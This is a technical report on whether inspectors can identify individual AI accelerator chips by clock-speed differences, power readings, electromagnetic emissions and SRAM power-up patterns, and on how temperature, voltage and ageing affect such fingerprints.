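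The simulation shows that the curves could contain enough information, but an accelerator on a board would be harder to measure than a bare chip. The board's capacitors and voltage regulators dominate the impedance at low frequencies. The chip's contribution is clearer at higher frequencies, typically tens or hundreds of megahertz, but the inspector would need electrical contact close to the package. Replacing a capacitor on the board could also change part of the curve, even though the chip is the same.

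### How much do GPUs of the same model differ?

A GPU's power manager raises the clock speed and voltage until the chip reaches its maximum speed or its power limit. Suppose two GPUs each have a limit of 300 watts, and one leaks 40 watts while the other leaks 60. The first has 260 watts left for computing and the second has 240, so the second has to run at a lower clock speed. On a demanding program, both GPUs draw 300 watts but run at different speeds.

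Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, found this pattern in five large computing clusters, using over 18,800 hours of data from more than 90% of the GPUs. In one test, two Nvidia V100s multiplied matrices, both at 44 °C and at nearly the same power. One ran at 1,327 megahertz and the other at 1,440, and their running times differed by 8%. Leakage is a likely reason, although Sinha and colleagues did not measure it separately.

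The choice of program determines which reading is useful. On one of the V100 clusters, a molecular simulation that mostly waits for memory kept the GPUs well below their power limit. Nearly all of them ran at the maximum clock speed, and their performance differed by less than 1%, but their power draw varied by 20%. An inspector could therefore compare clock speeds when a program pushes the chips to their power limit, or power draw when it doesn't.

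Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (*ClusterBench*, 2026) found similar differences on newer hardware. They tested 304 Nvidia A100s and 384 H100s repeatedly over several months, and matrix-multiplication speed varied by up to about 5% between units. They report that repeated results from a single component stayed within 1%, but their detailed examples are CPUs in two servers, not GPUs.

Dividing the spread between GPUs by the variation on one GPU gives roughly how many levels a speed test could distinguish. The spreads from Sinha and colleagues exclude extreme outliers.

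| Cluster | GPUs in the cluster or test | Spread between GPUs | Variation on one GPU | Approximate levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 27,648 V100s | 8% | 0.12% | 67 |
| Longhorn | 416 V100s | 9% | 0.44% | 20 |
| Corona | 328 AMD MI60s | 7% | 6.06% | 1 |
| Alex and Helma | 304 A100s and 384 H100s | up to 5% | under 1% | 5 |

Even on Summit, the best case, each level would contain about 400 GPUs on average. On Corona, repeated measurements of one GPU varied almost as much as measurements of different GPUs. Running a second program might add little information, since 8 of the 10 slowest GPUs in Longhorn's matrix test were also outliers when they trained an image-recognition model.

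Some of the differences may also come from the server rather than the chip. Neither team moved GPUs between servers to see whether the differences moved with them. On Frontera, another cluster that Sinha and colleagues tested, two unusually slow GPUs in one cabinet led the operators to investigate the pump that stirs the cooling oil. On Summit, some GPUs drew as little as 255 watts while running at the usual speed. These GPUs were concentrated in a few rows, and there were more of them on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, which is hard to explain by differences in the silicon alone.

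Other clusters have shown larger spreads. *GEM* (Wawdhane, Kumar and Das, 2026) tested 128 Nvidia L40 data-centre GPUs running a language model, and the fastest processed 27.7% more text than the slowest. Within one server of eight GPUs, the difference was 7.7% over a week. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres, from V100s to H200s. The spread between GPUs ranged from 1.64% to 14.04%, depending on the test.

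A larger spread helps identify individual GPUs only if each GPU keeps its place within it. When Golden and colleagues repeated tests 1,000 times on a typical GPU, the times varied by 0.98% to 6.46%, and temperature limits set by software accounted for 76% of the changes in clock speed. They also found that the average clock speeds of 286,212 fully busy H100s ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. A GPU near the bottom of that range may be overheating or short of power, and a repair could raise its clock speed again.

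### Recognising a processor by how it changes speed

The way a processor changes speed under a varying load could provide many numbers instead of one. Swift (2024), in *CPU-Auth*, used this to recognise visitors' devices by their main processors. The program runs in a web page, which cannot read the clock speed, so it infers the speed from how long a task takes:

1. Start a heavy calculation on every hardware thread of the processor. Alternate between calculating and sleeping, so that the processor keeps changing its voltage and clock speed.
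2. Meanwhile, repeatedly time a fixed task, which consists of generating 1,000 random numbers.
3. Store the times in order. They get shorter when the processor speeds up and longer when it slows down.
4. Compare this series with an earlier one and decide whether the same device produced both.

Swift collected more than 50,000 time series from visitors to a website, but only 225 devices supplied more than one. The test was to tell whether two series came from the same device. Half the pairs did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best neural network was right 95% of the time on devices it had not seen in training. Two other networks reached 92.5% and 52.5%, and a simpler method that stretches the series in time to align them reached 69.1%.

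The 95% accuracy may rest on very few pairs. Swift set aside 9,448 pairs for testing, but the scores of all three networks exactly match results on only 40 pairs, such as 38 right out of 40. Dividing 9,448 pairs into batches of 64, the size Swift used, leaves a final batch of 40, so the program may have scored only that batch. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 83% to 99%. The published scores also imply that the best network wrongly accepted about 9% of the pairs from different devices as matches.

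Swift's pairing procedure may have made the test even easier, because it matched every series from a device with every series from the same device, so each series was also paired with itself. Swift left the harder problem of telling apart devices of the same model to future work, along with the effects of temperature and elapsed time. The result therefore gives little reason to think the method could distinguish two accelerators of the same model.

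There is some evidence that data-centre GPUs of the same model take different amounts of time to change clock speed. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) measured how long four A100s in one server took to switch between pairs of clock speeds. All four were in the front row, to avoid the effects of heat from one row on the other, and their delays still differed. A GPU supports many pairs of clock speeds, so the delays could form a long fingerprint. However, the study covered only four GPUs and did not try to match them again later, so it is not yet clear whether the differences identify a chip.

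### What do an accelerator's power sensors measure?

An accelerator's reported power includes much more than the leakage of its compute die. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) used the power counters on AMD's MI300X, which report average power over each millisecond. The recorded total includes the GPU, its memory stacks and losses in the board's power supply.

An inspector could try to separate leakage from switching power, the power that transistors use when they change state. At a fixed voltage and temperature, switching power is proportional to the clock speed and leakage does not depend on it. If an accelerator draws 400 watts at 1.2 gigahertz and 320 watts at 0.9 gigahertz, a straight line through the two readings reaches 80 watts at zero clock speed, which is the estimate of leakage. But an error of 1 watt in the lower reading changes the estimate by 4 watts, and the 80 watts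 would include any power that the memory and board draw regardless of the clock. The inspector would also have to stop the power manager from changing the voltage along with the clock speed.

Differences between boards' voltage regulators also affect the power reading. If an accelerator draws 700 watts, a difference of one percentage point in its regulators' efficiency changes the reading by about 7 watts. An honest owner who replaced the board could therefore change the fingerprint while keeping the same chip. An inspector who did not trust the reported figures could attach a meter to the accelerator's power input, but that measurement would still include the regulators' losses.

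Reported power figures may also be estimates. Jain and colleagues explain that a power-management system can measure power at the board's supply, which is accurate but slow, or estimate it digitally, which is faster but less accurate. If firmware estimated power from the chip's activity using the same formula on every accelerator, the estimate would miss most of the difference in leakage between chips. An inspector would need to know whether the firmware reports a measurement or an estimate.

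Ordinary AI work makes the readings less steady. Jain and colleagues found that an MI300X running language models repeatedly drew more than its 750-watt limit, occasionally reaching 1.7 times that limit. The power manager responded to each peak by changing the clock speed, so the same calculation ran at different speeds at different times. Capping the clock speed and fixing the state of the memory clock made the chip's behaviour more repeatable. An inspector would therefore do better to stop the owner's work and run a long, steady test program with the clocks fixed.

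A measurement of an accelerator's total power combines several pieces of silicon. On the H100s that Ujeniya and colleagues tested, memory power counted towards the same limit as the rest of the GPU, and GPUs whose memory drew more power tended to compute more slowly. The MI300X has eight compute dies, each with its own process variation. If the dies vary independently, the relative spread of their combined leakage is about a third of that for a single die. To examine one die, an inspector would need a more local measurement, such as one of the electromagnetic emissions that its changing current produces.

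## Can electromagnetic emissions identify a chip?

Researchers have used electromagnetic emissions to identify individual microcontrollers in the laboratory with better than 99% accuracy. The method did much worse in a later test, in which a researcher removed and refitted the chips between measurements. It appeals to inspectors because they can use their own contactless probe instead of trusting the figures an accelerator reports about itself. The experiments used small microcontrollers, not GPUs, so the method's performance on accelerators has to be inferred.

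### Why a working chip radiates

When a gate's output switches from 0 to 1, a short pulse of charging current flows in from the supply. The changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in any loop of wire nearby. A near-field probe is a loop small enough to sit over one part of a chip. Its voltage *v* depends on how fast the current *I* changes:

v = M × dI/dt

The mutual inductance *M* depends on the probe's size, distance and orientation. If *M* is 10 picohenries and the current rises by 10 milliamps in a nanosecond, the probe produces 0.1 millivolts.

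The chip's wiring acts as the transmitting antenna. *Understanding and Countermeasures against IoT Physical Side Channel Leakage* describes the wire layers of a chip as unintended antennas and proposes a design that makes these antennas shorter and weaker. *MAGNETO* (2020), which identifies USB flash drives by their magnetic emissions, similarly explains that harmonics couple into very small wires and make them resonate.

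Process variation alters the timing and shape of each pulse. If a gate's transistors are slightly weak and take 3% longer to move the same charge, the pulse is 3% longer and 3% lower, so its slope, which the probe responds to, is about 6% smaller. The next gate on the path also switches slightly later. Two chips that run the same instructions on the same data therefore emit the same sequence of pulses with small differences in height and timing. The impedance of each chip's supply network also alters the pulses slightly.

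Because many gates switch at once, much of the random variation averages out, as it does in a measurement of total power. But each clock cycle uses a different set of gates, so recording the emissions over many cycles gives many partly independent measurements.

### From a recording to a fingerprint

The best-documented method is RF-DNA, short for radio-frequency distinct native attributes. According to *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks and Discussion on their Case-Progressing Potential* (2019), it is a way of recognising individual radio transmitters, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, from their signals. Cobb, Garcia and colleagues (2010), in *Physical layer identification of embedded devices using RF-DNA fingerprinting*, applied it to chips that are not meant to transmit anything. Cobb, Temple and colleagues (2013), in *Intrinsic Physical Layer Authentication of Integrated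 Circuits*, a patent application from the same Air Force group, explain the procedure:

1. Fix a probe over the chip. The group scanned the first chip for the spot with the strongest emission at its clock frequency, about 29.5 megahertz, and used a motorised table to keep the probe in that position for every chip.
2. Let the chip warm up for about ten minutes, because its emissions change with temperature. Then have it repeat a fixed series of operations on fixed data.
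3. Record the probe's voltage during each run. The chip signals the start of a run on one of its pins, so that the recordings, or traces, line up. The group took a billion samples per second and kept 500 traces per chip.
4. Calculate the signal's amplitude, phase and frequency at every instant. Subtract the average from the amplitude and the frequency, and divide each by its largest value.
5. Divide the first 16 clock cycles into 16 equal segments, and treat the whole stretch as a seventeenth.
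6. For each segment, calculate the standard deviation, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the amplitude, phase and frequency. This gives 17 × 3 × 4 = 204 numbers, which are the fingerprint.
7. Use the enrolled fingerprints to find the combinations of those numbers that best separate the chips, and assign each new fingerprint to the most likely chip.

For a segment with *N* samples *x* and an average of μ, the statistics are

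variance: σ² = (1/N) × Σ(x − μ)²

skewness: γ = (1/(N × σ³)) × Σ(x − μ)³

kurtosis: κ = (1/(N × σ⁴)) × Σ(x − μ)⁴

Variance measures how much the signal moves, skewness measures whether it moves further in one direction than the other, and kurtosis is high when a few samples lie far from the rest. The invented segments below have the same total, but the pulse on chip B is spread over two samples.

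| Chip | Samples | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 4.0 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 1.56 |

Step 4 divides by the largest value, which makes the amplitude less sensitive to the probe's height but discards any information in the overall strength of a chip's emissions. A quarter of the 204 numbers add little, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

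### Results on a laboratory bench

In a 2010 paper, Cobb and colleagues reported correctly identifying chips with the same part number and production lot 90% to 100% of the time, as long as the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 12 decibels. At 12 decibels, the signal has about 16 times the power of the noise.

The experiment in the patent application used four PIC24FJ64GA002 microcontrollers from one batch, a 16-bit type common in products such as garage-door openers. Cobb and colleagues compared them three at a time, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They trained the classifier on 400 of each chip's traces, tested it on the other 100, and repeated this with different splits until every trace had been tested. They also added artificial noise to the traces to imitate worse measurement conditions. Accuracy was 99.9% at signal-to-noise ratios of 20 decibels or more, and no better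 than guessing at −5 decibels or less. For one set of three chips, it was 90.1% at 9 decibels and a little over 40% at 0 decibels.

Even among four chips, some pairs were more alike than others. At 9 decibels, the classifier assigned one in eight of the first chip's traces to the third chip, but fewer than one in fifty to the second. A larger stock of chips would contain pairs that are even more alike.

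*Exploitation of Unintentional Information Leakage from Integrated Circuits* (Cobb, 2011) tested 40 nearly identical devices and identified them correctly more than 99.5% of the time, with an average equal error rate below 0.05%. The equal error rate is the false match rate at the acceptance threshold where it equals the false non-match rate. The group later published its method in a security journal, in *Intrinsic Physical-Layer Authentication of Integrated Circuits* (Cobb, Laspe and colleagues, 2012). *Comparison of Radio Frequency Distinct Native Attribute and Matched Filtering Techniques* (Stone, 2016) reports that the 40 chips were PIC microcontrollers and that accuracy stayed above 90% at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 decibels or more.

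If an inspector could achieve an equal error rate of 0.05% on 20,000 accelerators, they would wrongly reject about ten, and about ten other chips would pass as any given enrolled chip. But 40 microcontrollers are too few to show how often such close matches would occur in a large stock, as are the 24 H200s in Tee and Happel's test.

The four-chip test has a more serious weakness for this purpose. Each chip's training and test traces came from one series of recordings, with the chip in the same place under the probe. Anything else that stayed the same during those recordings, such as a slight tilt of the chip in its holder, could have helped the classifier tell the chips apart. An inspector's second measurement would come months or years after the first, when the chip might have been moved.

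### Taking the chip out and putting it back

Stone, at the same institute, measured ten Texas Instruments MSP430F5529 microcontrollers, each on its own circuit board, in a purpose-built holder. He returned the probe to the same horizontal position every time, but removing and refitting a chip still changed the emissions enough that he could often tell which session a trace came from. He therefore recorded each chip in five separate sessions and used traces from all five for both training and testing.

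Stone enrolled eight of the ten chips, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. He used the other two to test how well the system rejected outsiders presented as one of the eight. An inspector who suspects a substitution needs to know something similar. Stone tried the Air Force group's classifier, a neural-network classifier, and a direct comparison of each trace with each enrolled chip's average trace. The results below are for his least noisy condition, 30 decibels.

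| Method | Right chip among eight | Average equal error rate, enrolled chips | Against outsider A | Against outsider B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DNA with the group's classifier | 75.7% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 18.4% |
| RF-DNA with a neural network | 61.1% | 34.6% | 31.5% | 36.5% |
| Direct comparison of traces | 52.5% | 33.1% | 4.8% | 21.8% |

An equal error rate of 16% would be too high for checking thousands of chips. The outsiders also came from an older revision of the microcontroller, which may have made them easier to reject than a substitute of the same revision as the genuine chip would be.

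These figures are for decisions based on single traces of about 15 microseconds. An inspector could reduce the effect of random noise by recording thousands of traces in a few minutes and combining them. However, combining them would not remove any shift caused by refitting the chip, because it affects every trace in a session in the same way. A returning inspector would also have to identify the chip from traces recorded in a new session, whereas Stone's classifier was trained on some traces from every session it was tested on.

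Refitting may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy. Stone suggests that Texas Instruments' process might leave smaller differences between chips, and he had chosen the probe's position to suit the direct comparison. One chip was far easier to recognise than the others, at 97.4%. It had probably spent more time switched on, and ageing is a plausible cause because *Effect of high temperature ageing on electromagnetic emissions from a PIC microcontroller* (Dawson, Flintoft and Duffy, 2014) reports a shift in the frequency of emissions after heating. The chip was also one of the three Stone had used to choose the probe's position.

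The microcontrollers may have been distinguishable partly because each generated its own clock signal. The average clock period of Stone's ten chips ranged from 943.6 to 955.4 nanoseconds. A GPU normally derives its clock from a reference on the circuit board, so its exact frequency would help identify the board more than the chip.

Changing the measuring equipment raises a similar problem. Air Force researchers repeated RF-DNA tests on ten industrial controllers with a different make of receiver and compared the accuracy with earlier results. Matching a trace from one receiver to an enrollment record made with another is harder, because every probe, cable and filter alters the signal differently. Inspectors would have to keep the enrollment equipment or calibrate its replacement against it.

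Recent work has mostly aimed to recognise counterfeits. Koegel, Brand and colleagues built an inexpensive scanner that moves a probe across a chip (*Identification of Counterfeit Integrated Circuits using a Low-Cost Near-Field Microprobe Scanning Setup*, 2025). A counterfeit often contains a different circuit, which changes the emissions much more than process variation does, so the scanner may be unable to tell apart two genuine chips of the same design.

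### What would an inspector still have to trust?

The timing results and power readings described earlier reach the inspector through the owner's server, where software could alter them. With a near-field probe, the inspector can record the chip's electromagnetic emissions on equipment the owner has never handled. The method also needs no test mode, factory key or change to the chip. Cobb and colleagues point out that any special hardware goes into the reader, and one reader can measure many chips.

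But the chip still has to run the right program. If the owner's software ran a slightly different program, a genuine chip could fail the test, or the emissions could contain something the owner had added. The inspector should therefore supply the program, choose some of its input at the last moment and check the output. A correct output shows only that some chip did the calculation, so the inspector still needs the emissions to show that it was the chip under the probe.

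The emissions can also help to check the program. *Analyzing software using unintentional electromagnetic emanations from computing devices* develops ways to use them to follow a program's execution. Stone cites an experiment in which emissions revealed an altered encryption routine on an MSP430 microcontroller, with an equal error rate of at most 10% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. Recognising single instructions is harder. Another group recognised them with 87.7% accuracy on real code, but it had removed the package from a simple 8-bit chip and measured at 20 positions. Stone left the package on and tried to tell 12 instructions apart, and was right 11% of the time, against 8% by chance.

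A probe good enough to identify an accelerator might also pick up traces of a secret key or a customer's data, which gives the accelerator's owner reason to worry. Cobb's dissertation also examines how emissions leak information from encryption circuits. As with a clock sweep, the owner would want to clear the memory before the measurement, and would also want to examine the instrument. The inspector would then need assurance that nobody had tampered with the instrument during the examination.

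Huan (2023), in *Contact-Less Integrity Verification of Microelectronics Using Near-Field EM Analysis*, has the chip deliberately emit a code, which avoids much of the difficulty of reading faint differences. A program might make an accelerator emit a code by switching between heavy and light work, but any other accelerator running the program could emit the same code, so the code would not identify the chip.

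### Measuring an accelerator

None of these experiments tested the method on a packaged accelerator, so the difficulties below and the possible ways around them are inferences from physics and the microcontroller results.

#### Metal above the chip

A heat sink or a liquid-cooled cold plate covers an accelerator, often with a metal heat spreader underneath. A magnetic field that enters copper weakens by a factor of about 2.7 over each skin depth, which is approximately

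δ = 66 micrometres / √f

where *f* is the frequency in megahertz. At 1.5 gigahertz, a typical GPU clock speed, the skin depth is 1.7 micrometres. A plate 2 millimetres thick would block the field completely, and only what leaked around the edges could reach a probe. The underside of the package faces a circuit board, whose copper layers block the field as well.

Without its cooler, an accelerator that draws 700 watts would overheat almost at once under full load. It might run a light program at a low clock speed without overheating, or the inspector could fit a special cooler with an opening for the probe. Either way, someone would have to take apart and reassemble part of an expensive server.

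Moving the probe further away would greatly weaken the signal, because the field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance. The four-chip experiment lost all its accuracy as the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27 decibels, the best tested, to −5 decibels. That 32-decibel drop corresponds to a signal 40 times weaker, which would occur at only 3.4 times the original distance. Averaging 1,000 aligned traces would recover 30 decibels if the chip repeated the program with the same timing each time.

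Lower frequencies pass through metal more easily. Some researchers have fingerprinted computers' main processors using magnetic signals below 100 kilohertz. At 10 kilohertz, about 5% of the field would get through a 2-millimetre copper plate. But signals at these frequencies follow the chip's total current and the board's voltage regulators, so they would probably have the same weaknesses as a power reading. From further away, a receiver picks up emissions from the whole machine. *EM-ID* uses these emissions to track electrical devices without tags. This method could help an inspector recognise a server, but not the GPU inside it.

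#### Many units and several dies

A microcontroller runs one simple program, but an H200 has 132 SMs that can all work at once, and their combined emissions would average out most of the random variation. The inspector would do better to run the program on one SM at a time, as DrawnApart does with a GPU's execution units. This could yield up to 132 fingerprints from different parts of the chip, far more than a microcontroller offers. Parts of the idle SMs' clock circuits may keep running, which would add a background signal.

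The same approach could distinguish the compute dies in a package such as AMD's MI300X. The inspector would need to know which die a program was running on. The memory stacks and connecting circuits would also add their own emissions.

#### Speed and alignment

The Air Force group's oscilloscope took about 34 samples per clock cycle. The same detail at a GPU clock speed of 1.5 gigahertz would require about 51 billion samples per second, more than the 40 billion that Stone's oscilloscope could take. Lowering the clock to 300 megahertz would reduce the requirement to about 10 billion. The differences in gate delay would remain as long as the supply voltage stayed the same.

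Lining up the traces could be harder. An accelerator has no convenient pin that a program can use to send a signal, although a pause followed by a burst of work should be visible in the emissions. A GPU also schedules threads and memory requests differently from run to run. A short calculation that runs within one SM and uses no memory outside it would probably repeat most exactly.

#### Neighbouring equipment

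Servers commonly hold eight accelerators, along with fans, network cards and voltage regulators, all of which can interfere with the measurement. Averaging reduces interference that is unrelated to the program's timing. It would not reduce emissions from a neighbouring GPU running the same program in step, so the inspector would have to keep the neighbouring GPUs idle. Moving the accelerator to a shielded enclosure would block most of the interference, but the measurement would include the effects of a different board or power supply unless the inspector moved those too.

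#### Placing the probe

If a probe sits 2 millimetres above a circuit, raising it by 0.1 millimetres weakens the field it measures by about 14%. RF-DNA removes most of a uniform change like this. A sideways shift is worse, because it changes which circuits contribute most to the signal. The inspector could bolt the probe to the cooler's mounting holes so that it returns to nearly the same place at each visit.

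Scanning the chip would make the exact position less important, because software could shift the new map until it lined up with the enrolled one. Stone measured at 625 points to find the best position. At one second per point, a scan of that size would take about ten minutes. To test whether the maps can be matched, researchers could scan a few dozen accelerators of one model, remove and replace their coolers, move them to different servers, then scan them again and compare the new maps with the old ones.

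## How stable are the fingerprints across temperature, voltage and age?

The power-up pattern of SRAM is stable enough to identify a chip after large changes in temperature and, on simple chips, after two years of continuous use. Heat and age typically change between 3% and 15% of the pattern, while two different chips differ in nearly half of it. The stability of GPU timing fingerprints is much less certain. In one experiment, a restart alone spoiled many of them, and there seem to be no published tests of whether a data-centre accelerator's timing fingerprint survives a restart, a change in temperature or a year of use.

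### Which shifts can an inspector cancel out?

Suppose an inspector times three paths on a chip at enrollment and again at a later visit. The invented delays below are in picoseconds.

| Measurement | Path A | Path B | Path C | Order, fastest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At enrollment | 300.0 | 306.0 | 309.0 | A, B, C |
| Every path 4% slower | 312.0 | 318.2 | 321.4 | A, B, C |
| Paths 6%, 4% and 2% slower | 318.0 | 318.2 | 315.2 | C, A, B |

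In the second row, every path has slowed by at least 12 picoseconds, which is more than the original gap between A and C. But B still takes 1.02 times as long as A and the order is the same, so an inspector who compares ratios or rankings would not notice the change. In the third row, the average slowdown is also 4%, but both the ratios and the order have changed.

A drop in supply voltage resembles the second row, though not perfectly. By the delay formula given earlier, with α = 1.3, a gate with a threshold of 0.31 volts is 3.0% slower than one with a threshold of 0.30 volts at a supply of 0.75 volts. At 0.70 volts it is 3.3% slower, so the ratio changes slightly but the order stays the same. Rankings therefore remove the effect of voltage more completely than ratios do, but they discard the sizes of the differences, and noise can make two nearly equal paths swap ranks.

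Temperature affects a chip's paths less evenly. Copper's resistance rises by about 12% over 30 degrees, which slows paths with long wires. Transistors change less, because heat lowers their threshold voltage but also makes it harder for charge to move, and the two effects partly cancel. This unevenness comes from the design and is much the same on every chip of a model, so an inspector could measure it on a few sample chips and subtract it. To subtract the part that varies from chip to chip, the inspector would have to measure each chip at the temperature in question.

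A good comparison can keep a designed-in PUF's output mostly stable as temperature and voltage change. Katzenbeisser and colleagues tested their 96 chips from −40 to 85 °C and at supply voltages up to 10% above and below normal. The PUF that compares pairs of ring oscillators had an average error below 6% across all conditions.

### SRAM at different voltages and temperatures

An SRAM cell has this kind of comparison built in, because its power-up value depends on which of two neighbouring transistors starts to conduct first. Anything that shifts both transistors' threshold voltages equally therefore leaves the value unchanged.

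Schrijen and van der Leest (2012), in *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, tested seven types of memory made in processes from 180 down to 65 nanometres. They powered the chips at 90%, 100% and 110% of the normal supply voltage and counted the bits that differed from a reference reading at the normal voltage. For every type, the average error stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its usual level. Schrijen and van der Leest had expected this because the cells settle during the first half of the voltage's rise, before its final level can affect them.

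Temperature had a larger effect. The table shows the average share of bits that differed from a reference reading at 20 °C, and the highest share on any one memory.

| Memory | Process | Memories tested | −40 °C | 20 °C | 80 °C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypress | 65 nm | 10 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| Virage, 32-bit | 90 nm | 34 | 14.8% | 2.9% | 6.5% | 19.6% |
| Virage, 64-bit | 90 nm | 34 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 7.7% | 17.6% |
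| Faraday | 130 nm | 40 | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| Virage | 130 nm | 40 | 12.0% | 4.8% | 10.5% | 20.5% |
| Cypress | 150 nm | 8 | 6.7% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| IDT | 180 nm | 8 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 8.4% | 9.3% |

The worst reading, 20.5%, came from the 130-nanometre Virage memory, which also had the least distinctive patterns. Copies of this memory differed from each other in 45.1% of their bits on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. The worst reading would still have passed an acceptance threshold of 25%, which is almost nine standard deviations below the average difference between copies.

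A data centre is unlikely to reach −40 °C. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested a more realistic range, enrolling 28 microcontroller boards at 25 °C and measuring them again at 10 and 50 °C. The average error on one model rose from about 4% to 5.3% at both temperatures. On the other it rose to 6.8% at 10 °C and 7.7% at 50 °C, and the highest single reading was 11.4%. The models differed even though the manufacturer makes both in a 90-nanometre process and sells them as one family, so an inspector could not assume that an error rate measured on one accelerator model holds for another.

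Zeinzinger and colleagues conclude that the error depends on how far the chip is from its enrollment temperature, not on the temperature itself. They also found that the boards' built-in temperature sensors varied substantially from one reading to the next. An inspector who wants to repeat the enrollment conditions might therefore do better to control the coolant temperature than to rely on the accelerator's own sensor.

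A small change in each cell is enough to explain errors of this size. Suppose warming changes each cell's mismatch by a random amount with standard deviation σ_T. The earlier formula for the share of cells that differ between two readings then becomes

share = (1/π) × arccos( σₘ² / √( (σₘ² + σₙ²) × (σₘ² + σₙ² + σ_T²) ) )

where σₘ and σₙ are again the standard deviations of the mismatch and the noise. With noise one-tenth as large as the mismatch, the share is 4.5% when the temperature stays the same. It rises to 7.7% if warming typically changes the mismatch by one-fifth.

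Chips made in newer processes also show a more regular change with temperature. Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns*, measured SRAM in a 7-nanometre Xilinx chip and a 14-nanometre NXP chip. As the chips warmed, alternating groups of columns became biased toward 1 and toward 0, and the share of cells starting as 1 ranged from roughly 42% to 58% across the groups. The two halves of a cell draw current through slightly different wires, and Masoumian and colleagues think this gives one half an advantage that grows with heat. Neighbouring groups have opposite biases because their cells are mirror images.

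This effect depends on the layout, which all chips of a model share, so heat makes their patterns slightly more alike. If every cell in a group has a 57% chance of starting as 1, two chips still differ in 49% of those cells. The larger problem is that a chip enrolled cold will show extra errors when warm. If the share of ones in a group rises from 52% to 57%, at least 5% of the group's cells have changed. Nvidia's A100 also uses a 7-nanometre process, although its memory may have a different layout.

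### Enrolling at several temperatures

Since the error grows with the distance from the enrollment temperature, an inspector can reduce it by recording each chip at several temperatures and comparing a new reading with the record taken at the nearest one. With records at 20, 40, 60 and 80 °C, a chip anywhere in that range is at most 10 degrees from one of them. For their H200 fingerprints, Tee and Happel suggest either something similar or a model that predicts how a fingerprint changes, so that the inspector can correct for the change.

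A timing program can warm a GPU by running work on it before taking measurements. SRAM is harder to test at a chosen temperature, because the inspector has to cut the power to get a new pattern, and the silicon starts to cool at once. The inspector would need to hold the coolant at each temperature and wait for the chip to settle. If each of four temperatures took ten minutes, each server would lose 40 minutes of work, or about 13,300 accelerator-hours across 20,000 accelerators.

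Extra records also give a substitute chip more chances to match. If the inspector accepts a chip that comes close to any of four records, the false match rate can be up to four times as high as with one record. This hardly matters for SRAM, where the rate is close to zero, but it would matter for a weak fingerprint such as a power reading. The inspector can avoid the problem by using the temperature to choose one record before looking at the fingerprint.

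Another possibility is to ignore the unreliable cells. Maes, of the Dutch company Intrinsic-ID, modeled some bits of a PUF as failing much more often than others, instead of making the usual assumption that all are equally likely to fail. His model fitted his measurements at different temperatures almost perfectly. An accelerator has far more SRAM than identification requires, so someone with access to the pattern could read it at the highest and lowest temperatures and keep only the cells that give the same value every time.

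### How transistors and wires age

Cooling a chip back to its enrollment temperature should undo most of the effects of heat. Ageing is harder to undo, and three processes cause most of it.

**Bias temperature instability** raises the threshold voltage of a transistor that stays switched on, because charge gradually gets trapped in and around the insulating layer under its gate. Higher voltage and heat speed it up. It generally affects the transistors that pull a signal up to 1 more than those that pull it down to 0. According to *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs* (Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, 2024), part of the shift fades after the voltage is removed, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, while the rest is permanent or nearly so.

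**Hot-carrier damage** occurs when a strong electric field gives some moving charges enough energy to enter the gate's insulating layer. The damage is mostly permanent and usually happens while a transistor is switching, so it is often worse in circuits that switch frequently. Santana-Andreo and colleagues found that a related kind of damage, which most studies of SRAM fingerprints leave out, also affects transistors that are off but have a high voltage across them.

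**Electromigration** is the gradual movement of metal atoms along a wire that carries a dense current. It thins the wire in one place and piles up metal in another, which raises the wire's resistance and can eventually break it. It should affect path delays and the resistance of the supply wiring more than the power-up pattern of SRAM.

Transistors on the same chip age by different amounts, which makes the change harder to cancel. If they aged equally, the inspector could cancel most of it with ratios or rankings. An SM that has worked harder will have aged more than its neighbours. Even when Santana-Andreo and colleagues stressed 50 identical transistors in the same way, the damage varied widely from one to the next. Leakage fingerprints are especially vulnerable because leakage is so sensitive to the threshold voltage.

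### Why new chips drift fastest

Engineers commonly describe the threshold shift from bias temperature instability with a power law:

ΔVth = A × tⁿ

Here *t* is the time under stress and *A* depends on the voltage, the temperature and the transistor. The exponent *n* is often about 1/6. *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025) uses 1/4 for a 14-nanometre process. The table gives the total shift at different ages as a percentage of the shift after one year.

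| Age | n = 1/6 | n = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 37% | 23% |
| 1 month | 66% | 54% |
| 6 months | 89% | 84% |
| 1 year | 100% | 100% |
| 3 years | 120% | 132% |
| 5 years | 131% | 150% |

With an exponent of 1/6, about two-thirds of the first year's shift happens in the first month. A chip enrolled at one month old would shift by 34% of the first-year amount by the end of the year, and a chip enrolled at one year old would shift by another 31% of that amount over the next four years. With an exponent of 1/4, these figures become 46% and 50%, so late enrollment still helps, but less.

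Manufacturers often run new chips for some hours at high voltage and temperature to expose early failures, a step called burn-in. Much of the fingerprint's early drift can also happen during this step. In the FPGA experiment described earlier, Alam and colleagues estimated that 16 hours of such treatment equalled 92 days of ordinary use. A manufacturer that enrolls chips at the factory should measure them after burn-in, since the drift would make an earlier record out of date.

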